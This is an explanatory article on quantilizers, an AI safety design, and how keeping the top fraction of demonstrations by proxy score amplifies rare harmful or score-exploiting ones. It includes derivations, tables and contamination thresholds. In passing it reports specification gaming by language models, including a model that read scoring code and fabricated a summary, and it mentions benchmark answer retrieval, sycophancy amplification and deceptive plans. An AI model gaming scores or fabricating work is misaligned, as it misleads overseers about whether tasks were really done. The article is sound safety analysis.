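# How a quantilizer amplifies rare harmful demonstrations

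## What is a quantilizer, and what does its cost guarantee promise?

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that acts on an imperfect measure of success. It starts from a trusted source of actions, usually a record of what people have done or a model trained on one. It ranks those actions by the measure and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed the design in 2015. Its main attraction is a guarantee that it does, on average, no more than a fixed multiple of the harm the trusted source would have done by itself, whatever harm the measure overlooks.

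Such a guarantee is needed because developers train AI systems on proxy scores, which are measures that stand in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy score without doing the intended task. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a well-known case in which a system learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It steered in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished the race.

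Searching harder makes this worse. A proxy score may match the real goal quite well over the actions people ordinarily take. But the highest-scoring action out of a huge number is likely to rank first partly because of an error in the score, and a wider search can find larger errors. In a passage that Taylor et al. (2016) quote in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that when an objective leaves out some variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Someone may care about one of those variables.

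Language models are not strict maximisers, but training rewards them for scoring well, and they show the same failure. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every frontier model they tested did so at least sometimes in most of the settings. In one setting, the model had to complete a set of tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format of the answer, and made up a summary. The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and found that it raised the rate of such behaviour by between 32% and 170%. Newer models still do this. Rogero cites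 a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software-engineering benchmark. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer.

One way to avoid this is to ignore the score and imitate people. A perfect imitator takes strange, high-scoring actions only as often as its demonstrators do, but it also performs no better than they do on average, which defeats much of the purpose of building it. Taylor's design is a compromise between imitating people and maximising the score.

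### How a quantilizer chooses

The first ingredient is the base distribution D, which gives each action a its probability D(a) before any selection. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, suggests that D might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The second is the proxy score, U(a). The third is the cut-off q, above 0 and at most 1, which sets how much of the base distribution to keep. The agent sorts the actions by U, keeps the best-scoring ones until their combined probability under D reaches q, and draws one of these at random with probability proportional to D(a).

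The fraction q is therefore a share of the probability under D, not of the number of actions. Suppose the best-scoring action has probability 6% under D, the runner-up has 8%, and q is 10%. The first action fits entirely within the top 10%, so the quantilizer picks it 60% of the time. Only 4 of the runner-up's 8 percentage points fit, so the quantilizer picks it the other 40% of the time. When actions tie at the boundary, the designer may order them arbitrarily.

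Taylor's example was an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it caused a crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the base distribution is 1,000 trading plans drawn up by human traders, all equally likely, and the proxy score is expected profit. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the 100 plans with the highest expected profit and picks one at random. This raises each of those plans' probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

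At q = 1 the quantilizer discards nothing, so it is an imitator. As q shrinks towards 0, selection gets stronger and the quantilizer approaches a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under D. In Carey's version, the agent ranks the recorded demonstrations and learns to imitate only the top fraction. A designer with a good generative model of human behaviour could instead sample many actions from the model, score them and draw from the best.

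A quantilizer chooses its action by a random draw, unlike the older idea of a satisficer, which accepts any action good enough to pass a threshold. Taylor et al. describe a satisficer that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would pass. It might also build a maximiser to do the job, since this too would meet the threshold. The threshold does nothing to discourage extreme plans. A quantilizer, however, will rarely take an action that people would almost never take, however well it scores, because its random draw is weighted by the base distribution.

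### The cost bound

That last claim has an exact form. Let Q(a) be the probability that a quantilizer with cut-off q picks action a. Actions wholly inside the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, actions below it have Q(a) = 0, and an action on the boundary falls somewhere between. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm it does that the proxy score does not record, and assume that this is never negative. Then:

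1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.
2. Q(a)·c(a) ≤ D(a)·c(a)/q for every action a, because c(a) is not negative.
3. Adding up over all actions, the expected hidden cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under D.

The third line is the cost bound. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected hidden cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what the hidden cost is, which actions incur it or how to measure it.

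Suppose one of the 1,000 trading plans would set off a crash costing $1 billion and the other 999 do no hidden harm. Drawing a plan from the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of $1 million. If the crash plan is among the 100 most profitable, the 0.1-quantilizer picks it with probability one in a hundred, so the expected cost is $10 million, which is ten times the base cost and exactly the limit. If the crash plan ranks lower, the quantilizer never picks it. A maximiser has no such limit, and if the crash plan is the most profitable, it picks that plan every time, at a cost of $1 billion. With a million plans instead of a thousand, the maximiser could multiply the base cost by a million, while the quantilizer could still multiply it by at most 10.

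The bound concerns averages. It leaves room for a catastrophe on any particular draw, so long as the catastrophe is rare enough under D.

### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any strategy that keeps expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function.

The argument has two steps. First, any strategy that meets the cost condition must keep the probability of each action a at or below D(a)/q, the same cap a quantilizer obeys. If a strategy exceeds that cap for some action, an adversary who chooses the cost function can put all of the hidden cost on that action, and the strategy's expected cost then exceeds 1/q times the base cost. Second, a strategy under that cap gets the highest expected score by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows,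 then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantilizer is defined.

This optimality is a worst-case result that assumes the designer doesn't know where the harm lies. Taylor et al. justify quantilizing by supposing that the unknown cost function is the least convenient one that still gives the average action a low expected cost. A designer who knows something about where the harm lies, for example that one trader's plans are suspect, may be able to do better than a plain quantilizer.

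### What the guarantee presumes

The cost guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected hidden cost to 1/q times that of its base distribution. If that factor is ten, the limit may be tolerable when the base distribution's expected harm is trivial, but probably not when it is serious. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the base distribution has a low expected hidden cost, which the mathematics does not ensure. Taylor et al. call this the main problem with quantilizers. The designer needs a distribution that is safe to sample from at random but whose top 1%, say, still contains actions likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict. If people succeed at a task only once in a million attempts, q has to be around one in a million before the quantilizer reliably succeeds, and a limit of a million times the base distribution's expected cost offers little reassurance.

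Carey turned the presumption into a definition. The agent's true performance on an action is the sum of the proxy score U(a) and a hidden reward I(a), which the agent never observes. Where I(a) is negative, its size is the hidden cost. A distribution of demonstrations is "k-adequate" if its expected hidden reward is at least −k, meaning that the demonstrators lose no more than k on average through things the score leaves out. The idea is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the score but must then show it by example. For instance, a driving instructor who never mentions checking the mirrors can still teach the habit by doing it.

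When k is known and hidden reward is never above zero, the cost bound implies that a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the demonstrators average 50 points on the proxy score, the top tenth of their actions average 80, the top hundredth average 90, and k is 1 point. Imitation guarantees 50 − 1 = 49. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 80 − 10 = 70. A 0.01-quantilizer guarantees 90 − 100 = −10, which is a worse guarantee than imitation's. As q shrinks, the expected proxy score can rise only as high as the best demonstrated actions, while the penalty k/q grows without limit.

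Carey then considered hidden reward that can also be positive. The result depends on whether that reward has an upper bound, a lower bound or neither. In the table, E_Q[U] and E_D[U] are the expected proxy scores of the quantilizer and the demonstrators, and c is a positive number.

| Range of hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0, no floor | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q |
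| At most c, no floor | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, no ceiling | Maximiser or imitator, whichever figure is higher | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| No floor, no ceiling | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

The second row has an extra term because hidden benefits can mask hidden harms. If some demonstrations do unrecorded good, the average can look adequate even though others do a lot of damage, and selection by proxy score may then discard the helpful demonstrations and keep the harmful ones. With q = 0.1, k = 1 and a ceiling of c = 5, the guarantee still holds, but the maximum loss it allows rises from 10 points to 55.

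When outcomes have a floor but no ceiling, a quantilizer is a poor compromise. No action can lose more than c, so the agent may as well take the action with the highest score and accept that loss. Quantilizing gives up some of the score without improving the worst case. The agent could instead imitate the demonstrations and accept a loss of k.

When hidden reward has neither limit, every strategy except exact imitation loses its guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and some other action less often. Suppose the first action carries a huge hidden loss, and the second carries a hidden benefit just large enough to offset that loss in the demonstrators' average. The demonstrations remain k-adequate, but the strategy incurs more of the loss and collects less of the benefit. Scaling up both makes its performance arbitrarily bad. Taylor had noticed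 a related problem. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and also when the agent makes many decisions in a row.

How restrictive this is depends on the task. Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, including a pinball game where the only hidden item was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The hidden reward in that game can only be zero or negative, so the guarantee applies. This is harder to claim for an agent that runs a company or advises a government, because its actions have large unrecorded effects, both good and bad. The guarantee covers cases where the proxy score overstates how well an action turns out, but it does not protect good effects that the score leaves out.

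Designers who are worried about damage lose little by assuming a ceiling, and the derivations that follow assume that hidden costs are never negative. The other assumption, a small k, is harder to accept. Carey's reasoning about the forgetful teacher fits a demonstrator who is competent and means well, but large collections of demonstrations come from many people, some of whom may be careless or hostile. In the example, one trader might have drawn up the crash plan on purpose, and another might have found a way to inflate the reported profit of a worthless plan without meaning to hurt anyone.

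A harmful demonstration is a recorded action that does damage or exploits the proxy score, whatever the demonstrator intended. The contamination rate, ε, is the total probability that the base distribution gives to harmful demonstrations. One harmful demonstration among 1,000 equally likely ones gives ε = 0.001. If each harmful demonstration has a hidden cost L and all the others have none, the demonstrators' expected hidden cost is εL, so k must be at least εL. The cost bound holds mathematically for any ε, but the quantilizer can still pick each harmful demonstration up to 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and an action designed to exploit the proxy score is likely to rank near the top.

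## How does keeping only the top fraction make a rare harmful action common?

Suppose a designer has 10,000 equally likely demonstrations, of which 50 are harmful, so ε is 0.5%, and the harmful ones rank in the top 50 because they exploit the proxy score. An agent that imitated the demonstrations at random would take a harmful action about once in 200 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 5% keeps the 500 highest-scoring demonstrations, including all 50 harmful ones, so it takes a harmful action one time in ten. With q = 1% it keeps 100 and takes a harmful action half the time. With q = 0.5% it keeps only the 50 harmful ones, so every action it takes is harmful.

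The number of harmful demonstrations stays at 50 while the number of harmless ones falls from 9,950 to 450, then to 50, then to zero. Each remaining demonstration, harmful or not, becomes 1/q times as probable.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting as stringently as possible might leave only bad apples. The paper warns that a designer can keep tightening a quantilizer, each step appearing to improve performance while adding risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". The failure can look sudden because, in the example above, cutting q from 100% to 5% raises the harmful share by less than 10 percentage points, while cutting it from 5% to 0.5% raises it by another 90.

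### The general rule

Harmful demonstrations rarely fill the top places so neatly. The pass rate, h, is the share of them that score high enough for the quantilizer to keep. The harmful share after selection then follows in three steps:

1. Harmful demonstrations have total probability ε under the base distribution, so those that pass have total probability εh.
2. Everything the quantilizer keeps, harmful or harmless, has total probability q.
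3. The quantilizer draws from what it keeps in proportion to the base distribution, so it picks a harmful action with probability εh/q.

The amplification factor is the new harmful share divided by the original share, ε, which equals h/q. In the example with q = 5%, all the harmful demonstrations pass, so h is 1 and the factor is 20. The harmful share therefore rises from 0.5% to 10%.

This factor cannot exceed 1/q, because h is at most 1. It also cannot exceed 1/ε, because the harmful share cannot exceed 100%. If the designer in the example cuts q to 0.1%, the quantilizer keeps ten demonstrations, all harmful. Only a fifth of the harmful ones now pass, so the factor stays at 200 instead of rising to 1,000. Chemists who use computers to pick promising compounds from large libraries track the same ratio, with the same two upper limits. They call it the enrichment factor, as *Structure-Based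 Virtual Screening* explains, and they want it to be high.

The first ceiling is a special case of the cost bound. If every harmful action has a hidden cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected hidden cost is the probability of harm, and the bound limits it to ε/q. The same limit applies to corruption of the feedback that the agent learns from. If the human policy leads to corruption with probability ε, the quantilizer does so with probability at most ε/q. When the kept fraction q is twice ε, the bound allows a probability of harm of up to one half.

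Whether harmful actions become more or less common depends on how h compares with q. The change in their share is ε(h − q)/q.

If the proxy score is unrelated to harm, harmful demonstrations pass at the same rate as the others, so h equals q and their share doesn't change. In the example, with such a score and q = 5%, the 500 selected demonstrations would include about 2.5 of the 50 harmful ones, which is still 0.5%.

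If harmful actions tend to score high, h is greater than q and their share rises by a factor of up to 1/q. Selection makes the agent safer than its demonstrators if harmful actions tend to score low, because h is then less than q. For example, if q = 5% and one of the 50 harmful demonstrations passes, the harmful share falls from 0.5% to 0.2%.

Scores trained on human preferences can favour a fault in some situations and penalise it in others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied language models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They proved that two related methods of optimising a score make a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the extra weight each method gives to high-scoring answers. For a quantilizer, the same condition reduces to h > q.

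The researchers tested how often a real score favours sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, drawing N responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and keeping the highest-scoring one. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the score favoured it and fell on the others. This supports the rule about direction, but because the experiment did not use a quantilizer, it does not show how much a quantilizer would amplify sycophancy.

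### When the scores overlap

The counting example assumes that every harmful demonstration outscores every harmless one. More realistically, the two groups' scores overlap. Suppose the scores of harmless actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of harmful actions are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and ε is 1%. The typical harmful action then outscores about 98% of harmless ones, but many harmless actions still outscore many harmful ones.

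To find the harmful share, the designer first needs the score t at which the top fraction begins. This is the value at which the harmless and harmful actions above it add up to q:

0.99 × P(harmless score > t) + 0.01 × P(harmful score > t) = q.

The second probability is h. Solving for several values of q gives:

| Cut-off q | Score needed, t | Pass rate h | Harmful share after selection | Ceiling on that share |
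|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.87 | 87% | 4.4% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.70 | 62% | 12% | 20% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.46 | 7% | 73% | 100% |

A stricter cut-off removes most of the harmful actions, but it removes an even larger fraction of the harmless ones, so the harmful share keeps rising. With these two distributions, a harmful action is e^(2s − 2) times as likely as a harmless one to have a score of s. This ratio is about 4 at a score of 1.7 and about 137 at 3.46. Harmless actions are 99 times as common before the cut-off, so an action is more likely to be harmful than harmless if its score is above about 3.3.

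The harmful actions also raise the cut-off. If all the demonstrations were harmless, the top 1% would begin at a score of 2.33. With the harmful actions included, it begins at 2.46, because they occupy nearly a third of the top 1% and push out harmless ones. The higher cut-off excludes some harmful actions too. A designer who calculated the pass rate from the harmless-only cut-off would get 37% instead of 32%, and would overestimate the harmful share by the same amount. The pass rate therefore depends on q and ε as well as on how well harmful actions score.

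Average scores can be misleading about whether selection will make harmful actions more common. Suppose that harmful actions score slightly worse than harmless ones on average, with a mean of −0.5, but their scores vary twice as much, as those of risky plans might. With ε still at 1%, selection at q = 50% reduces their share to about 0.8 times what it was, but selection at q = 5% multiplies it by 2.8, and at q = 1% by 7.7. Strong selection favours harmful actions because their wider spread puts a larger fraction of them than of harmless actions at the very top.

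*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for scores with normally distributed errors. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, the very highest scores go mainly to those answers. In one simulation, choosing the top-scoring answer from ever larger samples eventually made the results worse, although the score had a rank accuracy of 83%. A designer who checks only how well a score ranks actions overall could miss this problem.

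### Which harmful demonstrations score well

A demonstration that exploits the proxy score has a high pass rate almost by definition, because the exploit raises the score. In Carey's pinball game, a player can trap the ball, nudge the table to keep it there, and collect points indefinitely. A recording of a player who had mastered this would probably rank near the top, so h for such recordings could be close to 1.

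Careless mistakes are different because many of them lower the score, as when a trader enters an order wrongly and loses money, and selection removes these. A mistake that has no effect on the score passes at about the rate q. But carelessness can also raise the score. A programmer who skips a security check may finish sooner, and if faster work scores higher, h will exceed q even though the programmer meant no harm.

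Malicious actions have no fixed pass rate either. Hiding a back door in otherwise ordinary code doesn't change how the code scores, so h should be near q. But a saboteur who knows that the agent will copy only the top fraction has a reason to make the code excel at everything the score measures, which pushes h towards 1. *Embedded Agency* calls the general problem "adversarial Goodhart", in which other agents deliberately manipulate a proxy and make it a worse guide.

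School testing offers an example of people exploiting a score. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago public schools, using answers to a standardised test from 1993 to 2000. They searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and barely rose, or fell, the next, and where pupils' answers showed suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. At that rate, cheating classrooms could make up 80–100% of the top 5% by score gain, so a school district that picked a classroom at random from that group and copied its methods would risk copying the cheating.

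That range is a ceiling, and we can't tell from the study how close the real figure would come. Jacob and Levitt's method assumes that cheating makes large gains more likely and tends to miss cheating that had little effect on scores, so the study gives no estimate of h. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a 2002 retest that gives better evidence that cheating produced the gains. The school system retested 117 classrooms under close supervision. In those that Jacob and Levitt had flagged for large gains and suspicious answers, scores fell by more than a full grade equivalent. In classrooms that had also made large gains but had normal answers, reading scores rose slightly.

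When the base distribution is a model trained on human text, it may also produce plans that no demonstrator would have written. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers this way, gives the example of prompting a language model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish a task. The model might instead write as a less good person who believes they are good. The essay argues that stronger selection makes bad outcomes more likely because it favours plans from more capable and less typical authors, possibly including a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

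The rule h/q narrows this concern, because a plan gains probability by scoring well rather than by being unusual. The concern is strongest where harmful intentions come with unusual skill, since skilled authors' plans tend to score well.

### Where the harm has to lie

The conditions are easier to see on a plot where each action is a dot, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its hidden cost on the vertical axis. The quantilizer keeps only the dots to the right of a vertical line. Harm to the left of the line makes no difference, however severe, because the quantilizer never takes those actions.

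In the case that suits a quantilizer, most dots form a large cluster with middling scores and low costs. A thinner band to the right has better scores and costs that are still low. A much sparser group at the far right has the best scores and very high costs. Placing the line at the start of the thin band keeps many good actions and only a few terrible ones. If the line is too far to the left, most of the actions kept are mediocre. If it is too far to the right, only the costly group remains, as in the counting example at q = 0.5%. If the thin band is missing, so that every high-scoring action is costly, moving the line cannot help and the designer needs a better score.

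The vertical axis matters because the harmful share counts a nuisance and a disaster equally. Of the 50 harmful demonstrations, 49 might have a hidden cost of 1 each and the last a cost of 1,000. If only the last one scores high enough to pass at q = 5%, the harmful share falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, but the expected hidden cost rises from about 0.1 to 2. That is a factor of 19, almost the maximum of 20 that the cost bound permits. A low pass rate is therefore reassuring only if the worst actions do not pass.

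The line also has to depend on probability, not on distance from the best score. An alternative design could keep every action that scores within, say, 10% of the best available, which would avoid filling the selection with mediocre actions when good ones are rare. But if a few exploits score far above everything else, they may be the only actions within that range, and the agent would then choose an exploit every time. The limit of 1/q would no longer apply, leaving only the limit of 1/ε.

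Real proxy scores differ in what they rank highest. Gui and colleagues measured how the true quality of answers changes with their rank on the proxy score. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks, using 32 responses to each prompt, and compared the top four responses with the average. A quantilizer with q = 12.5% would draw at random from those four, so the comparison shows whether it would have beaten plain imitation. In 59 of the 65 combinations it would have done at least as well. In the other six, all on a code-generation benchmark, the top four contained a larger proportion of incorrect programs than the full set did. These were ordinary errors, not planted exploits, and they were not always rare.

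The fault can also lie so near the top of the ranking that it matters only under strong selection. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues used the Tulu-3 8B reward model to rank 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The top-ranked 1% were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when the input contained both the question and the answer, but 3.1 points less often than average when it contained only the answer. Even with only the answer, the model's rank accuracy was 58%, better than chance. Hiding the question in a different way did not reproduce the failure, so the changed input format may have caused it. Such a fault would do little damage to a quantilizer at q = 20%, where the top 1% makes up a twentieth of the selection, but would affect the whole selection at q = 1%.

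## What share of harmful demonstrations makes the guarantee worthless?

The cost bound holds at any contamination rate, but contamination raises the base distribution's own cost, and the bound rises with it. With q = 5%, the bound is 0.2 if the demonstrators' hidden cost averages 0.01, and 200 if it averages 10. Both bounds are correct, but a bound of 200 is useless to a designer who can tolerate a cost of only 1 per decision.

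### The tolerable rate

Let C be the hidden cost of each harmful demonstration, and let B be the designer's budget, meaning the largest expected hidden cost per decision that the designer will accept. Harmless actions may also have small hidden costs, such as a little wasted time. Call their average c0. The tolerable contamination rate then follows in four steps:

1. The base distribution's expected hidden cost is εC + (1 − ε)c0.
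2. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that.
3. This limit stays within the budget if εC + (1 − ε)c0 ≤ qB.
4. Rearranging gives ε ≤ (qB − c0)/(C − c0).

With q = 5%, C = 1,000, B = 1 and c0 = 0, the tolerable rate is 0.005%, or one harmful demonstration in 20,000. The earlier counting example had 50 harmful demonstrations among 10,000, which is 100 times that rate.

Even small everyday costs greatly reduce the tolerable rate of harmful demonstrations. If c0 is 0.02, the rate falls to 0.003%, and if c0 is 0.05, it falls to zero. This happens because c0 is an average over harmless actions, and the quantilizer may select mostly the costly ones. Suppose 5% of harmless actions cost 1 each and the rest cost nothing. If the costly ones all rank in the top 5%, every decision has a cost of 1, which is the whole budget. A designer who knows that every harmless action costs the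 same can use the higher limit q(B − c0)/(C − c0), which is still 0.00475% when c0 is 0.05.

The formula also assumes that every harmful demonstration scores well enough to pass. If only a share h of them pass and c0 is zero, the tolerable rate rises to qB/(hC), so a pass rate of 10% would allow ten times as much contamination. But a designer needs some reason to expect a low pass rate before basing a guarantee on it.

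### When the bound excludes nothing

If no action costs more than C, no agent can have an expected hidden cost above C. With c0 = 0, the quantilizer's cost bound is εC/q, which is at least C whenever ε ≥ q. In that range, the quantilizer's guarantee is no better than a maximiser's.

The table gives the bound for C = 1,000 and c0 = 0. The q = 100% column corresponds to plain imitation, and an entry of 1,000 means that the bound rules nothing out.

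| Contamination rate ε | q = 100% | q = 20% | q = 5% | q = 1% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Apart from imitation, only four of these combinations meet a budget of 1. For most purposes, the guarantee becomes useless long before ε reaches q. At q = 5%, the bound stops ruling anything out when 5% of the demonstrations are harmful, but it already exceeds a budget of 1 when about 0.005% are.

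If there is no limit to how much harm an action can do, no positive contamination rate is safe, because the tolerable rate shrinks towards zero as C grows. At q = 5% and B = 1, one harmful demonstration in a billion is too many if it does more than 50 million units of harm. Imitation has the same weakness, since its expected harm is εC, but the harm must be 20 times as large to exceed the same budget.

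A designer who can't estimate C can set a limit on the probability of harm instead. To keep that probability to at most p per decision, ε must be at most qp. This bound on ε doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be, but the designer can check the demonstrations against it.

### Good averages can hide bad demonstrations

The calculations above assume that hidden costs are never negative. When demonstrators also do hidden good, it can mask a surprising amount of harm.

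Suppose a company ranks its programmers' past programs by how many tests they pass. In 99% of cases, the programmer also made the code a little easier to maintain, a hidden benefit worth about 1.01 points. The other 1% of programs leak customer data, a hidden loss of 100 points each. The benefits and losses cancel, so the average hidden reward is zero. The programmers are fully adequate by Carey's standard, with k = 0.

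Now suppose the leaking programs pass the most tests. A 5% cut-off keeps all of them and fills the remaining four percentage points with good programs, so a fifth of the selected programs leak. The average hidden reward after selection is 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 1.01, or about −19.2 points. This is the worst case Carey's guarantee allows when hidden benefits can reach 1.01 points.

The designer can avoid this trap by adding up the harms separately from the benefits. The leaks do an average of 1 point of harm per program, so the ordinary cost bound gives a limit of 20 points. *Another view of quantilizers*, a short essay that derives the design from the tendency of a measure to fail once people optimise for it, makes the related assumption that the proxy score's average error over the base distribution is small. If the designer ignores the direction of each error, the average error here is about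 2 points, not zero. The essay then lets an adversary choose the true values. The adversary would never set them above the estimate, so hidden benefits do not improve the worst case.

Counting harms separately takes more work. The company could judge average performance from its profits or its customers' complaints, but somebody has to look at individual programs to find the total harm.

### When the agent decides many times

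A 1% chance of harm may be acceptable for a single decision but not for an agent that makes hundreds. At ε = 0.01% and q = 1%, each choice is harmful with probability up to 1%. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one harmful action is up to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An agent that samples from the base distribution has about a 1% chance over the same 100 choices. Lowering the quantilizer's chance to 1% would require a contamination rate of about one in a million.

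In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for chatbots. They noted that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so a behaviour that never appeared in testing may well appear in use. They also let the probability of bad behaviour vary by query, and observed that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce it.

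Contamination can vary between situations in the same way. Suppose ε still averages 0.01%, but all of it lies in one situation in 1,000, where 10% of the demonstrations are harmful. With q = 1%, a quantilizer that ranks actions separately in each situation could act harmfully every time that situation arose and never otherwise. Over 100 decisions, the chance of harm would drop from 63% to about 10%, but anyone able to create that situation could trigger the harm at will.

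Selection amplifies harms that take several steps much more than harms that take one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task, and shows that the risk depends heavily on whether a failed attempt wipes out earlier progress. Its model can be applied to a quantilizer. Suppose some damage requires two steps in order, and each step makes up 0.01% of the base distribution. If progress lasts, an agent that samples from the base distribution has about a 0.005% chance of completing both steps within 100 decisions. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, the chance can reach 26%, more than 5,000 times as high. If the second step must immediately follow the first, the chances are about 0.0001% and 1%, a ratio of roughly 10,000, or 1/q squared.

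These figures assume that each decision is an independent draw. An agent might instead pick one demonstrator at random and copy that person throughout. If 1% of the selected demonstrators are saboteurs, the chance of any sabotage stays at 1% however many decisions the agent makes, but an agent that picks a saboteur copies all of that person's harmful steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a case in which one hidden factor, present with probability r, determines whether every attempt succeeds, so two successes in a row have probability r, not r squared. Limiting the average risk of each step therefore doesn't by itself limit the risk of the whole sequence.

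### Selecting single actions or whole plans

The original cost bound applies to a sequence of decisions only if the agent treats the whole sequence as one action. Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. The cut-off is 12.5%, so the bound allows an expected cost of up to 8 times that of the base distribution.

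One agent quantilizes each game separately and draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. On a square plot of all possible pairs, these pairs fill a square in the top corner with 1/64 of the area. Suppose these pairs are all harmful and no others are. The base distribution produces a harmful pair once in 64 times, but this agent produces one every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base cost.

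Another agent ranks pairs by their combined score and picks at random from the top 12.5%, which are the pairs whose scores add up to at least 1.5. On the plot, these pairs form a triangle, and the harmful corner takes up an eighth of it. This agent therefore does harm one time in eight, which is 8 times the base rate and the most the bound permits.

The safer agent's numbers add up to 1.67 on average, less than the 1.875 for the agent that treats the games separately but more than the 1 for the base distribution. The gap in safety between the two agents widens with every further decision, because an agent that makes n separate selections can raise the probability of a particular combination of actions by a factor of up to (1/q)^n. To limit that factor to 100 over 100 decisions, such an agent would have to select from the top 95.5% of actions each time, which is hardly different from imitation.

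Separate selection stays within the ordinary limit of 1/q if the total hidden cost is the sum of the costs of the individual decisions. Taylor warned against assuming this, with the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade has a probability of 50% under the base distribution, so no agent can make any one trade more than twice as likely. But an agent that chose its trades so that the record formed a dangerous program would do enormous harm. An agent that quantilized each trade independently wouldn't do this, so the example shows only that costs can depend almost entirely on how decisions combine.

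The share of harmful demonstrations, ε, has no definite value until the designer decides what counts as an action, because a saboteur can spread the damage over several steps. For example, a programmer might build a back door out of five small changes, each harmless by itself. A reviewer would count no harmful demonstrations if they examined each change separately, but one if they examined the whole project.

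Carey chose whole policies, meaning complete rules for how to behave throughout a task. In the three test games, the proxy score and the hidden reward were both totals for a whole episode. With this choice, the cost bound applies once per episode and covers harm that comes from a combination of moves.

But whole plans are more likely than single actions to contain something harmful. If 0.01% of single actions are harmful and a plan consists of 100 independent ones, about 1% of plans contain at least one harmful action. If the quantilizer keeps the top 1% of plans, nearly all of them could be contaminated. That is worse than the 63% chance of at least one harmful action when each action is selected separately, though the expected number of harmful actions is at most about one in both cases. Selecting whole plans protects against harmful combinations of actions, but it doesn't compensate for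 a contamination rate that is already too high.

### How many clean checks would be enough

All these limits depend on knowing ε. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from and how a designer could estimate their expected error. Somebody can read the whole base distribution if it is a small archive, but for a very large archive or a model that generates new actions, the designer has to rely on a random sample.

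If the contamination rate is ε, an auditor who checks n randomly drawn actions has a (1 − ε)^n chance of finding nothing harmful, which is close to e^(−εn). This chance falls to 5% when εn is about 3, so an auditor who finds nothing harmful can say with 95% confidence that ε is below about 3/n.

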